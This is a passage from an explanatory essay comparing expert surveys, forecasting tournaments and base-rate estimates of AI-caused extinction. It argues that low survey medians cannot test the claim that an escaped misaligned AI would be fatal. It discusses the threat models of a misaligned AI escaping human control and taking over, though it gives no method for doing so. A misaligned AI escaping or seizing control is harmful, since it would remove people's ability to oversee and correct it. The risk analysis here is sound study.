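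*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces one of the 2023 questions, about how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The question had no time limit. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Because the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, someone who expected billions of people to live under AI rule forever, with no chance of extinction, should have answered with a high number.

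The organisers randomly gave other respondents slightly different wordings. Adding a limit of 100 years left the median at 5 percent. A version that asked only about disasters resulting from human inability to control AI had a median of 10 percent, even though a disaster from one cause can't be more likely than a disaster from any cause. Different people answered each version, so no one gave inconsistent answers, but the gap shows that a small change in wording can double the median.

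Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' objections to the framing of the survey's questions. Another worry is that people who fear AI are more likely to take part. AI Impacts answers that its invitation didn't mention risk, that about 15 percent of the roughly 20,000 researchers it contacted responded, and that almost everyone who started the survey finished it. It also found that the median was 5 percent among respondents who had thought only a little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the same as for the full survey.

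This is good evidence that worried activists didn't produce the result, but it is odd that people who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same answer as everybody else. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* doubts that most machine-learning researchers have any belief on this subject that a probability would capture, even if they give a number when surveyed. Another survey, Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts had limited exposure to basic AI safety concepts. The 5 percent median is therefore better evidence that researchers don't dismiss the danger than that the chance of extinction is 5 percent.

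Estimates can depend even more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk* surveyed people attending a public event on the subject at Harvard, using an adapted version of the question. Before the event, their median answer was in the range of 40 to 60 percent. This may partly reflect that they had chosen to attend, that the question asked about AI development continuing unimpeded, and that AI had advanced a good deal since 2023.

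### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, and not about disempowerment. It ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters.

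*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 debate between 11 participants who were worried about AI risk and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. "Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse that lasted at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. Losing power to AIs did not count by itself.

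The organisers also asked for the chance that more than 60 percent of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100. The worried group's median was 32 percent and the sceptics' was 1 percent. The medians differed by a factor of 167 on existential catastrophe but only 32 on mass death, so part of the disagreement seems to be about whether survivors could stay alive and recover.

A newer survey by the same institute asks about mass death instead. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers answers collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026 from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 percent of the world's people die within five years. The median expert's answer depended strongly on how fast AI improves:

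| Catastrophe by | If AI progress up to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Ten percent of humanity is 830 million people. Extinction would mean ten times as many deaths, so the chance of it should be lower than these estimates, perhaps much lower.

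Users of Metaculus, an online prediction platform, estimate the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that their mean estimate was 5 percent in March 2026, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

The table sets these estimates beside the one by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who wrote about misaligned AI in particular.

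| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Time limit | Does it count if people survive without power? | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Yes | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI reduces the population below 5,000 | 2100 | No | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 2100 | No | 0.38% |
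| Worried group, 2023 debate | AI causes extinction or a million-year collapse | 2100 | Only if the population or economy is tiny | 20% |
| Sceptics, 2023 debate | The same | 2100 | Only if the population or economy is tiny | 0.12% |
| AI experts, 2026, given rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | No | 10% |
| Bentham's Bulldog, 2025 | Misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone | None | Yes | 2.6% |

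The blogger's 2.6 percent also excludes catastrophes that people use AI to cause. He puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment through other routes like this at perhaps 8 percent.

### Why these figures can't test the claim about escape

Suppose, for simplicity, that AI can cause extinction only if a misaligned AI escapes. If F is the escape and E is extinction, then

P(E) = P(F) × P(E|F).

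Two researchers can give the same 5 percent chance of extinction and still disagree about whether an escape would kill everyone. One might agree completely with Yudkowsky and Soares that it certainly would, but think that an escape is only 5 percent likely. The other might think that an escape is 50 percent likely and has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and therefore that Yudkowsky and Soares are badly wrong about what it would lead to.

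So the low medians in surveys don't refute the claim that an escape would be fatal. If extinction can happen only through an escape, a 5 percent chance of extinction implies only that P(E|F) is at least 5 percent. If extinction can also happen without an escape, for instance because a government uses an obedient AI to start a war, P(E|F) could be even lower. It can also be far higher than the overall chance of extinction. The blogger's estimate rises from 2.6 percent to 80 percent once he assumes that alignment has failed and nobody has shut the AI down.

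The confusion can also make an estimate seem too pessimistic. If a takeover is 20 percent likely, Greenblatt's 25 percent implies a 5 percent chance of extinction by that route, which matches the researchers' 5 percent even though his figure sounds far more pessimistic. His figure also assumes that a takeover has happened, so it overstates the danger from an escape that people might still contain. If half of all escapes led to a takeover, the chance of extinction by that route after an escape would be about 12 percent.

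### Whether these judgements have a track record

Nobody can have a track record of predicting human extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction. Forecasters do have a record on shorter-term questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had been resolved, and both groups of forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress.

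In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and domain experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

The superforecasters' mistake about the Olympiad undermines any low estimate of extinction risk that relied on powerful AI being far away. It is a reason to raise estimates of the chance that people face a superintelligence this century. It isn't a reason to raise P(E|F), because it gives little evidence of what such an AI would do after taking over, and none of whether it would spare a village in Papua New Guinea.

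Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology. More accurate participants didn't have consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, which would be right about human extinction every year until the year it happened.

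Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), tried to rely less on intuition by looking at how often comparable things have happened, such as large animals dying out after humans arrived, new inventions proving disastrous, and products turning out to have serious defects. These comparisons give probabilities of extinction from AI by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The averages run from about 0.03 to 4 percent, depending on how one combines the comparisons.

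The inventions show why the range is so wide. No invention has ever killed everyone, so the estimate depends on how many threatening inventions people have already survived. Under a standard statistical assumption that Freitas-Groff uses, surviving n of them makes the chance that the next one is fatal

0.5 / (n + 1).

If 10 past inventions count as threatening, the risk from the next is about 4.5 percent, and if 100 do, it is about 0.5 percent. The estimate therefore depends on a judgment about whether inventions such as dynamite count as threatening.

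The same comparisons suggest that AI would control an average of about 16 to 26 percent of the resources now available to humans, a much higher figure than the probability of extinction. Because this figure is a share of resources and not a probability of takeover, dividing the probability of extinction by it doesn't give the chance that a takeover kills everyone. But the animal comparison does include takeovers by a more capable species. Humans now dominate most of the planet's land, and many of the species that lived there before them are still alive.
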